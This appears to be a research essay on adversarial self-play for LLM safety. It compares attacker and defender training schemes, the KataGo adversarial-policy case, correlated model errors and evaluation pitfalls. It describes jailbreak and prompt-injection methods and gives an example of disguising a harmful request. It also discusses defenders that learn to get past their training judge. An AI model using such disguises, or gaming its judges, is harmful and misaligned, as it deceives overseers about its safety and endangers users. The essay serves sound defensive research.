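The attack is a blind spot if $f$ is high but this number is close to zero. Suppose a run has 50,000 rounds and $f$ is 0.8. If the attacker writes the attack once in a thousand rounds and the judge catches 90% of the failures, the defender gets about 36 examples to learn from. If the attacker writes it once in a million rounds, the expected number is 0.036, so the run will probably end without any examples. The same happens if the attacker writes it once in a thousand rounds but the judge catches only one failure in a thousand. The first rewarded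 success matters most because training then makes the attacker more likely to try that attack again.

Even with an accurate judge, a blind spot can let training settle without reaching the Nash equilibrium on which Liu and colleagues base their safety guarantee.

### Three causes, and which of them separate weights could cure

**The attacker can't produce the attack.** In the extreme case, the attacker refuses to write attacks, as a safety-trained Llama did for Wen and colleagues. An attacker may also lack the knowledge an attack needs, or be limited to a format that rules it out. The attackers in Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and DACE write a single message, so they can't spread a harmful request over a conversation. *DACE* tested Qwen2.5-7B defenders with X-Teaming, which can. Before training, at least one of ten strategies worked for 94.9% of harmful goals. The rate was still 89.9% after Self-RedTeam,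 85.4% after MAGIC and 79.1% after DACE.

Separate weights can help find such a weakness if the developer uses them to give the attacker abilities the defender lacks, by starting the attacker from a different model or training it on examples first. They don't help if both roles start from the same model and the attacker never learns anything new. They also don't change a restriction on format.

**The attacker has no incentive to look for it.** Once an attacker has found one weakness, it gains nothing by looking for another until the defender learns to resist the first. *Active Attacks* (2025) periodically retrained the target on the attacker's successful prompts, which pushed the attacker towards weaknesses it had not explored. But the attacker still needs only one weakness at a time, and it may find an easier way to earn reward than attacking.

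Separate weights stop the defender's training from directly making the attacker tamer, but they don't encourage the attacker to explore. MAGIC's attacker has its own weights, yet *DACE* reports that it eventually became worse than an untrained one. On 600 harmful requests, the untrained attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time on average against four models not used in training. MAGIC's attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time after 150 steps, but only 14.3% after 300. A possible cause is the gap in MAGIC's reward, which lets an attacker limit its losses by turning a harmful request into an innocent question.

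**The judge doesn't recognise the failure.** Giving the attacker and defender separate weights can't fix this, because both still learn from the same judge's labels. The developer needs a better judge, or at least one that makes different mistakes.

### A weakness that KataGo never found in itself

The clearest known case comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo, an open-source program published in 2019, learned by playing itself, with one neural network playing both sides. The network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both outputs to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. By 2022, KataGo's network could compete with top professionals without searching,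 and with a few thousand visits it was much stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a separate program to beat the Go program KataGo. They froze KataGo, started the adversary from random weights, and trained it only on its own moves in games against the frozen copy, a method they call victim-play. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network for both sides. A random player would lose every game to the full KataGo, so the adversary first played early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

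The first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by tricking it into ending the game too early. It needed only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own training. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games prematurely, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a deeper weakness, which also worked against the original KataGo:

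| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

This second adversary plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

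KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work by the research group FAR.AI, that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play. The network therefore had too little data to learn about them, and what it had learned about ordinary groups did not carry over. In terms of the definition above, $p$ was tiny and $f$ was close to 1.

Self-play probably also kept $p$ low. The same network chose both players' moves, so when it wrongly rated one player's ring as safe, the opponent was unlikely to try to capture it. An adversary with its own network didn't share that mistake, and it earned a reward whenever KataGo made it.

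### Retraining KataGo against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of games against a version using 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the ring attack.

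Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program. *Beyond the Board* supplies the figure in the first row:

| Defence | New attack | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-picked ring positions (December 2023) | Another ring attack | 4,096 visits | 65% |
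| Same network | "Gift" attack | 512 visits | 91% |
| More hand-picked positions (May 2024) | A larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds against a separate attacker | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Same network | Fresh attacker | 512 visits | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | Another ring attack | 65,536 visits | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones and predicts that it will capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. According to the developer's comment, the network's predictions for these positions don't change when the rule changes. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, so self-play does little to train the network to account for it.

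The nine-round defence is the most relevant to red teaming because it alternates between training a defender and training a separate attacker. In each round, the defender trained until it could beat the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. A new version of the attacker then trained against the improved defender. With enough search, the final defender beat the first eight attackers but still often lost to the ninth. The fresh attacker started from an early checkpoint that hadn't yet learned the ring attack, but it still learned a version of the attack with less than 5% of the computing the defender had used.

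Separate weights were therefore enough to find the weakness but not to remove it. The defender learned to stop each version of the attack without learning the general principle, although human players find all the versions about equally easy to handle. KataGo's developer points out that ring positions differ in the size of the ring, the spaces inside it, the state of the stones it encloses and much else. Training gives an adversary little incentive to explore other combinations of these features once it finds one that works.

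The defence did make attacks require more computation. At 4,096 visits, the fresh attacker won only 4% of games, even after about 1,400 GPU-days of training. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo at that level of search.

### How far the Go case carries over

The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, so judging errors can't explain why self-play missed KataGo's weakness. Red teaming has the same two problems on the attacker's side, and its judge also makes mistakes.

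The two roles differ more in red teaming than in Go, however, which should make some blind spots less likely. A Go player has to protect its own position while attacking, so an odd plan that fails can lose the game. A red-teaming attacker has nothing to protect and loses only one round's reward if a strange prompt fails. Even Self-RedTeam, which uses one set of weights, is closer to victim-play in this respect than ordinary Go self-play is, because its attacker earns its reward by making the defender fail. Training also exposes a language model to many descriptions of unusual attacks before self-play begins, while KataGo had to discover everything through play.

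Other differences make the problem harder for language models. A language model accepts almost any text, while a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves. Wang and colleagues' adversary also trained for the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on one chip, far longer than the red-teaming runs described earlier, so a text attacker's failure to find a weakness in a few hours is weak evidence that none exists. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this difficult in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended applications. That seems right for the worst case, but the Go results don't show how common blind spots are in a particular language model.

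### Are two separate models independent?

Separate weights are most useful when the attacker doesn't share the defender's gaps, but results from Go suggest that separately trained programs may share them. Wang and colleagues trained their ring-attack adversary against KataGo. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which other groups had trained. Those rates are low, but an adversary that loses to amateurs should almost never beat a superhuman program. The three programs have different weights but learned by similar methods.

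For language models, researchers have mostly measured independence by comparing wrong answers on exams. Simple agreement is misleading, since two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

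Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually match on 95%, $k$ is about 0.72, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers' own measure, CAPA, also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. By this measure, leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

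*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models by how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when both were accurate. Choosing an attacker from another family should therefore help, but the benefit may shrink as models improve.

Mistakes also overlap across groups of models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong on MMLU-Pro, an exam with more than 12,000 questions. On seven of those questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong answer, whereas if they had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time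 on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

A group of attackers doesn't have to vote, because one successful attack is enough to give the defender something to learn from. Several attackers can therefore find more weaknesses than any one of them, even if they mostly miss the same ones. A panel of judges usually has to vote, so if most of its members make the same mistake, the panel's verdict will be wrong too.

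Judges also tend to favor models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' exam answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% compared with 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. AdvGame's judges come from the same families as its players, so they may have this bias too, though judging harm is a different task from marking an exam.

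All these studies measure wrong answers. For blind spots, we need to know whether the prompts a model rarely writes as attacker are also the ones it handles badly as defender. This overlap seems likely for subjects or languages that were rare in its training data, since the model would have had little practice at either role, but none of these studies tests for it.

Separate weights are least certain to expose a shared weakness when the two roles are adapters on one frozen base, as in La Malfa and colleagues' system, because most of what each role has learned still comes from that base. Two full models that start from the same weights have the same problem at first, though training can make them differ more.

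An attacker from another model family would probably teach the defender more. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones and found, across 12 pairs of models, that the strong model improved more on tasks where the two differed more. Their models were cooperating, so this supports using a different attacker only by analogy.

### Training against past attackers

Developers can also add variety by training the defender against more than the attacker's latest version. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents, language models that use tools such as a web browser. Its system, ARLAS, trains two models. The attacker hides instructions in a web page to make the agent leak a user's private information, and the agent has to finish its task without leaking anything.

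In each training episode for the agent, ARLAS picks an attacker at random from all the checkpoints saved so far. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so it gets no reward for attacks that work only on older versions. Using older attackers is meant to prevent the circling seen in the two-attack game, where the defender forgets one attack while learning to stop another. But it also gives the agent less practice against the newest attacker, which by the twentieth iteration appears in only about 5% of the agent's episodes.

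On the BrowserGym and AgentDojo tests, ARLAS agents leaked information less often and completed more tasks than the original models. They also resisted attacks better than agents trained with earlier automated red teaming. These comparisons support the method as a whole, but they can't show how much the past attackers contributed.

ARLAS has an unusually dependable judge, because a program checks whether the agent's action contains any of the private information. This should catch every exact copy but could miss a password that the agent encoded or reworded.

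Training against past attackers mainly keeps a defender from forgetting how to beat them. The final Go defender in the nine-round experiment could beat every earlier attacker, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to training data that still included games from all the earlier rounds. But it lost to new attackers. Training against old attackers covers only the weaknesses that those attackers found.

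### Rewarding new kinds of attack

*DACE* combines a memory of past attacks with a reward for trying new ones. It sorts attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and keeps an archive of successful attacks. Entropy, written $H$, measures how evenly the archive $\mathcal{A}$ is spread over the cells. A new attack $x$ earns

$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{H(\mathcal{A} \cup \{x\}) - H(\mathcal{A})}{\max_b\,\big[H(\mathcal{A} \cup \{x_b\}) - H(\mathcal{A})\big]}\right),$$

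where $x_b$ is an imaginary attack in cell $b$. The top of the fraction is how much the new attack evens out the archive, and the bottom is the most that any single attack could. Without this division, the reward would fade as the archive grew, because one more attack would barely change the total. An attack in the emptiest cell earns the full reward if it succeeds and half if it fails, so the attacker has a reason to explore before its first success.

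DACE chooses which archived attacks to replay against the defender by how dangerous they still seem. If an attack has $s$ recorded successes and $f$ recorded failures, its estimated success rate is $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9 at the start of each round, so old evidence loses weight. It then randomly draws a plausible success rate for each attack, with a wider spread when there is less evidence, and replays the attacks with the highest draws.

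A new attack starts with one success and an estimate of 0.67. If the defender resists it in each of the next two rounds, the estimate falls to 0.49 and then to 0.38. The system deletes the attack only after the second round, because deletion requires an estimate below 0.45 and enough evidence. Safety Self-Play, by contrast, removes an attack from its defender's pool after one good enough answer, so the defender can stop practicing against an attack that it refused only by chance.

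Late in training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the cells and MAGIC's used 46%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because DACE's attacker used many cells only rarely. The reported entropies are equivalent to about 32 equally common cells for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. DACE's attacker also labels its own strategies and earns a reward for rare labels, while the researchers labelled MAGIC's attacks afterwards. DACE's final archive is more varied, equivalent to about 74 equally common cells.

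There is better evidence that DACE's attacker kept improving. Its average success rate against the four outside models rose from 63.5% after 150 steps to 67.7% after 300, while MAGIC's collapsed. DACE's defenders also resisted five outside attack methods better than MAGIC's did, on all three models. One of these was GCG, whose strings are often unreadable and don't belong to any particular cell. On Qwen2.5-14B, GCG succeeded 7.5% of the time against DACE and 22.8% against MAGIC, so practice on varied attacks may sometimes help against a different kind. But DACE changed the attacker's reward, the replay system and the attacker's preparation together, so we can't tell from the comparison with MAGIC which of them helped.

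A grid also rewards only the kinds of variety its designers thought of. Its cells describe single messages, which may be one reason why attacks that were spread over a conversation still worked for 79.1% of goals.

### Dedicated exploiters

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, in a league of opponents. Besides the main players, the league included exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses in the other players and didn't have to be good all-round players themselves. The main players then practised against the exploiters. In red teaming, an exploiter would be a separate attacker trained against a temporarily frozen defender. The defender would then train on the attacks that succeeded.

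AlphaStar's league training produced a Grandmaster-level player in 2019. But KataGo was also very strong and still had blind spots, so playing strength alone doesn't show that exploiters removed AlphaStar's. Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues and other populations, which take more computation than plain self-play, may also be more robust, but they didn't test this in Go.

The nine-round Go defence comes close to such a test, since each attacker trained to exploit a frozen defender. Its results were mixed, but it used a single line of attackers, each continuing from the one before, and all of them exploited rings. Attackers that start from different models or different early checkpoints might search more widely, though the fresh Go attacker also learned a ring attack.

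The computing required is a serious obstacle to running many exploiters at once. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, including latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations directly. The defender could then practise on failures for which no attacker had found a prompt.

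## What do red-team results from such training show?

During self-play, the training log records how often the attacker's prompts draw answers that the judge labels harmful. If this rate falls, the defender may have improved. But the attacker may instead have got worse, or the defender may still be giving harmful answers in a form the judge misses. A developer can't tell from the log alone which of these happened.

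### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

The logged rate depends on the three chances that define a blind spot: that the attacker writes an attack ($p$), that the defender fails ($f$) and that the judge catches the failure ($j$). Summed over all types of attack $x$, and leaving aside harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags,

$$\text{logged success rate} = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x)\,j(x).$$

Suppose that early in training every prompt is a real attack, the defender fails on 60% of them, and the judge catches 90% of the failures. The log then shows a 54% success rate. Later it shows 18%. The table gives three possible causes and the result of some further checks in each case:

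| What changed | Log | Old attacks on new defender | New attacks on old defender | Second judge rescores the new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender fails on 20% of attacks | 18% | 18% | 54% | 18% |
| Attacker makes a real attempt only a third of the time | 18% | 54% | 18% | 18% |
| Judge catches only 30% of the new defender's failures | 18% | 18% | 54% | 54% |

The training judge scores every column except the last, and the second judge still catches 90% of failures. A developer who has saved old checkpoints can detect a weak attacker by replaying old attacks. Detecting a defender that has learned to get past the training judge requires a different judge, because this defender otherwise looks the same as one that has improved.

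Liu and colleagues sampled 4,527 attacker outputs from Self-RedTeam's Llama 3.1 8B between steps 100 and 200, and 25% were refusals to write an attack. For the Qwen models, the share was never above 0.11%. If the Llama defender failed on 20% of the real attacks, counting the refusals as failed attacks would lower the measured attack success rate to 15%.

They also compared two Llama checkpoints from about step 200, one whose attacker had begun to refuse and one whose attacker had not. The checkpoint with the refusing attacker resisted more of WildJailbreak's disguised attacks (26.2% succeeded, versus 33.2%), but it also answered fewer harmless prompts (80.8% versus 84.4%). This is only one pair of checkpoints, but the result fits their suggestion that a model's caution can carry over from one role to the other.

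The method with better training curves can also do worse on outside tests. In the same experiments, a defender trained on a fixed set of prompts quickly reached nearly perfect harmlessness in training and chose correctly between refusing and answering more often than the self-play defender. But it did worse than the self-play defender on most outside tests of disguised attacks. Its training prompts had become easy, while the self-play defender's kept changing.

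Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame with a judge that scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs as usual. Both attacker and defender appeared to earn higher validation rewards, but the finished defender was less safe and less useful. Comparing the reward curves was misleading because each run was scored by its own judge. The researchers also suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge that scored single answers.

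### Do attackers with their own weights attack better?

La Malfa and colleagues tested finished attackers on 100 harmful requests. Each attacker disguised the requests in the format it had used in training, and GPT-5.4 decided whether the answers gave "substantive harmful assistance". They tested the attackers against the untrained Qwen model of the same size, and then in cross-play, with each system's attacker facing the other system's defender. The brackets below give rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the sample size:

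| Attacker | Defender | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Untrained model | 18% (12–27) | 9% (5–16) |
| Own adapter | Untrained model | 35% (26–45) | 24% (17–33) |
| Shared weights | Trained with separate adapters | 6% (3–12) | 6% (3–12) |
| Own adapter | Trained with shared weights | 17% (11–26) | 18% (12–27) |

The comparison against the untrained model is cleaner because only the attacker changes. The adapter attacker leads by 17 points at 3 billion parameters and 15 points at 7 billion, with intervals of about 5–29 and 5–25 points, so chance in the choice of requests probably doesn't explain either lead. But the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Each kind of attacker was trained only once at each size, and another run could have produced a noticeably better or worse one.

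Part of the gap at 3 billion parameters comes from unusable prompts rather than weaker disguise. According to GPT-5.4's written analysis, which the paper prints in full, the shared attacker often wrote advice about prompt-writing, such as a suggestion to add more detail, instead of a prompt. The defender then had no harmful request to answer. The paper doesn't report what share of the prompts were usable, but if it were 60%, the shared attacker's 18% success rate would mean that 30% of its usable prompts worked, not far below the adapter attacker's 35%. The paper notes that the adapter attacker also made errors at this size, leaving stray references to an "original prompt" in its text.

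These failures still matter for training, because a defender learns nothing about jailbreaks from prompts that aren't jailbreaks. But they are weak evidence for the self-consistency argument, which predicts that the attacker will write attacks the defender can already handle, not that it will lose the ability to write attacks.

At 7 billion parameters, the shared attacker usually wrote coherent prompts but disguised their harmful intent poorly. In one example, both attackers started from a request to promote disordered eating. The shared attacker asked the defender quite openly to present restrictive eating as self-discipline, and the defender refused. The adapter attacker asked for a blog post on "mindful eating", and the defender largely complied.

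The adapter attackers also wrote much longer prompts, averaging 233 tokens (words or pieces of words) at 3 billion parameters and 251 at 7 billion, compared with 59 and 90 for the shared attackers. La Malfa and colleagues think length and varied wording are the main reasons for the adapters' success. At 14 billion parameters the lengths were almost the same (136 and 122), which makes this the most interesting size to test. But the team reports attack success only for the two smaller models, so the results don't show whether the adapters' advantage holds at 14 billion, where the shared defender did best on most benchmarks of harmful prompts.

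### Cross-play changes two things at once

La Malfa and colleagues conclude from cross-play that the shared-model defender is "markedly more permissive" than the adapter defender. The figures don't support this, because the two defenders never face the same attacker. The adapter attacker may do better in cross-play because it is stronger, because the shared defender is weaker, or for both reasons.

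The results against the untrained model allow a rough correction. Suppose each defender cuts every attacker's success rate by a constant factor. At 3 billion parameters, the cross-play rates differ by a factor of 17/6, or about 2.8. The attackers already differed by a factor of 35/18 against the untrained model, so

$$\frac{17}{6} \approx \frac{35}{18} \times 1.5.$$

Under this assumption, attacks get through the shared defender about 1.5 times as often as through the adapter defender. At 7 billion parameters, the factor is 1.1. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of roughly 0.5 to 4 and 0.4 to 3.5, so the shared defender could be the better one. Differences in attacker strength explain most of the cross-play gap.

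The constant factor may be wrong, since a defender could be unusually good against the attacker it trained with. A self-consistent blind spot would produce this pattern. Testing for it requires also pairing each attacker with its own defender, which the reported tournament did not do. At 3 billion parameters, the shared defender roughly halved the adapter attacker's success rate, from 35% to 17%. If it also halved its own attacker's rate, that attacker would succeed about 9% of the time. A rate of 1% would suggest that the defender had learned to stop its own attacker in particular, and that the self-play results overstated its safety.

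### Outside attack methods

A developer can avoid relying on either trained attacker by using attack methods that had no part in training. Liu and colleagues ran three against Self-RedTeam's Qwen defenders. Besides PAIR, they used X-Teaming, with ten plans per goal and three turns of conversation, and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that keeps the most promising prompts, recombines parts of them and makes small random changes. Success rates before and after self-play were:

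| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Every attack success rate fell, which is good evidence that the defenders learned more than how to stop their own attacker. Liu and colleagues go further and infer "robust defensive patterns". That inference is reasonable for PAIR, which succeeded 39–51% less often, but not for attacks spread over a conversation. The X-Teaming test of such attacks used only 50 goals, so the 8-point drop at 7 billion parameters amounts to four goals and the 10-point drop at 14 billion to five, and chance could explain either. Only the 3-billion-parameter model's drop, with an interval of about 10 to 42 points, is clearly larger than chance would produce, and attacks on that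 model still succeeded for 62% of goals.

Measurements of the improvement against PAIR also differ between groups. Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR against Self-RedTeam's published 7-billion-parameter model and found that self-play training cut the attack's success rate by 17%, from 45.0% to 37.2%. The original tests found a 39% cut. The two groups' success rates for the model before self-play training already differ by about 15 points, so their test settings can't have been the same.

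Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both cut the success rate of GCG attacks against Qwen2.5-7B from 61.6% to about 25%, although neither trains against GCG's unreadable strings. Some of what a defender learns from readable attacks evidently carries over to other kinds, whether the attacker and defender share weights or have separate ones.

### How far does AdvGame's attacker transfer?

Paulus and colleagues describe AdvGame's attacker as a general-purpose red-teaming tool that developers can use on "arbitrary" models. They tested it on HarmBench's harmful requests, letting it write ten prompts for each and counting the request as a success if any of the ten worked. The first three rows below are for this attacker, and the others are for established methods:

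| Attacker and defender | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's attacker, untrained defender | 55.6% | 34.4% |
| AdvGame's attacker, Self-RedTeam's defender | 40.9% | 15.9% |
| AdvGame's attacker, AdvGame's defender | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| PAIR, untrained defender | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| TAP, untrained defender | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| GCG, untrained defender | 61.6% | 42.8% |

AdvGame's attacker did better than PAIR and TAP against the untrained Qwen model, but it was the weakest of the four attacks against the untrained Llama model. It does not use the repeated cycles of feedback and rewriting that PAIR and TAP rely on. It also transferred to Self-RedTeam's defenders, which it had not faced in training.

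Every target in the table started from the same model as the defender that AdvGame's attacker trained against, so the results don't show how well the attacker would transfer to another model family. The evidence of transfer is better for the attackers from *DACE* and *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, which both succeeded against outside models. The attacker in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* shares its weights with its defender, so an attacker doesn't need separate weights to transfer.

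The 55.6% also isn't comparable with the 24% that the adapter attacker achieved against the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen, because ten tries give an attacker more chances than one. If each try on every request had the same independent chance $q$ of working, then

$$1 - (1-q)^{10} = 0.556,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.08$. If some requests were much easier than others, the average for a single try would be higher. So AdvGame's attacker could be weaker or stronger than the adapter attacker, and only a test with the same requests, tries and judge would settle it.

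AdvGame's attacker succeeded against its own defender 11.3% of the time on Qwen, slightly more often than PAIR or TAP, so the pair had not settled into attacks that never work. But GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time, so a developer who judged the defender by its own attacker would have underestimated its failure rate against GCG by more than half.

### Checking the judge

Liu and colleagues give three arguments that Self-RedTeam's gains don't come from satisfying WildGuard, its training judge.

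They first point to the version they trained with Qwen3Guard and scored with WildGuard. It improved on the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 measures. The more relevant comparison is with the untrained model, which it improved on in 10 of the 11. A defender that had never trained with WildGuard could hardly have learned that classifier's particular mistakes, though it could still have learned mistakes that the two classifiers share.

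The outside attacks add evidence because other judges scored them. A classifier released with HarmBench scored PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o scored X-Teaming. GPT-4o also planned X-Teaming's attacks, so it was independent of the defender's training but not of the attack.

Their last argument, that several benchmarks come with their own labels, is weaker. The labels record whether a prompt is harmful, but in their setup a classifier still has to decide whether the model refused it, based on the first 512 tokens of the answer. They also claim that scores improved on all these benchmarks, but Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

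An independent judge makes mistakes of its own, and these matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Let $m$ be the measured success rate, $c$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $b$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The true rate is

$$s = \frac{m - b}{c - b}.$$

With $c$ at 90% and $b$ at 5%, a measured rate of 18% means a true rate of about 15%, but a measured 6% means about 1%. Most of the shared attacker's 6% in cross-play could therefore be false alarms. Researchers could check this by reading the six flagged answers and a sample of the other 94.

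### A procedure for testing a defender

The tests so far suggest a procedure that would separate a safer defender from a weak attacker or a lenient judge:

1. Test every attacker against every defender, including the untrained model and each system's own pair. Comparing defenders against the same attacker rules out a difference in attacker strength, and the results for each system's own pair show whether its defender does unusually well against the attacker it trained with.
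2. Freeze the finished defender and train a fresh attacker against it. This tests whether the defender resists only the attackers it has met, as happened in Go. An attacker trained for just as long against the untrained model serves as a control, because one that fails against both models may simply be a poor attacker.
3. Use attackers from other model families, and at least one method that works over several messages. If they find failures that the original attacker missed, its common origin with the defender or its format may have hidden them. If they find none, a common weakness is less likely but still possible, since different families also make some of the same mistakes.
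4. Score the answers with a judge that had no part in training, and have people check a sample of both its verdicts. This rules out most gains that come from satisfying the training judge.
5. Measure over-refusal on the same frozen defender. Attackers should disguise harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that a defender can't do well by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak.

Checking whether models still answer harmless prompts can reverse a ranking based on attack success. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with LLM-LAT, a defence that uses latent adversarial training. On Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench's disguised attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against LLM-LAT and 13.8% against Self-RedTeam. But LLM-LAT's model answered just 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while Self-RedTeam's answered 94.8%.

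All these tests need more than 100 requests. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time, the uncertainty is about 6 percentage points either way with 100 requests and about 2 with 1,000.

The main tests in these three papers cover different parts of the procedure:

| Step | La Malfa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attacker against every defender | Partly: untrained model and cross-play, but not each system's own pair | Outside attackers only, before and after training | Mostly: four attackers and three defenders, but not Self-RedTeam's attacker |
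| Fresh attacker trained on the frozen defender | No | No, but PAIR and AutoDAN search for attacks on it | No, but PAIR, TAP and GCG search for attacks on it |
| Other families and several messages | No | X-Teaming, with a GPT-4o planner | Outside methods, but one message at a time |
| Independent judge | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o and HarmBench's classifier | GPT-4o and HarmBench's default judge |
| Over-refusal | XSTest and WildJailbreak | XSTest and WildJailbreak | XSTest and WildJailbreak |

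Wen and colleagues paired MAGIC attackers with MAGIC defenders, which comes closer to a full table in one respect, but all the models came from the same run, so they could share its blind spots.

The largest gap in these results is that no fresh attacker has been trained against the finished defender. PAIR and similar methods adapt to a frozen defender one request at a time, but their underlying models don't learn from one request to the next. A trained attacker could discover a weakness on one request and exploit it on all the others. Liu and colleagues could run this test in a few hours by repeating their attacker-only baseline with the finished Self-RedTeam defender held fixed.
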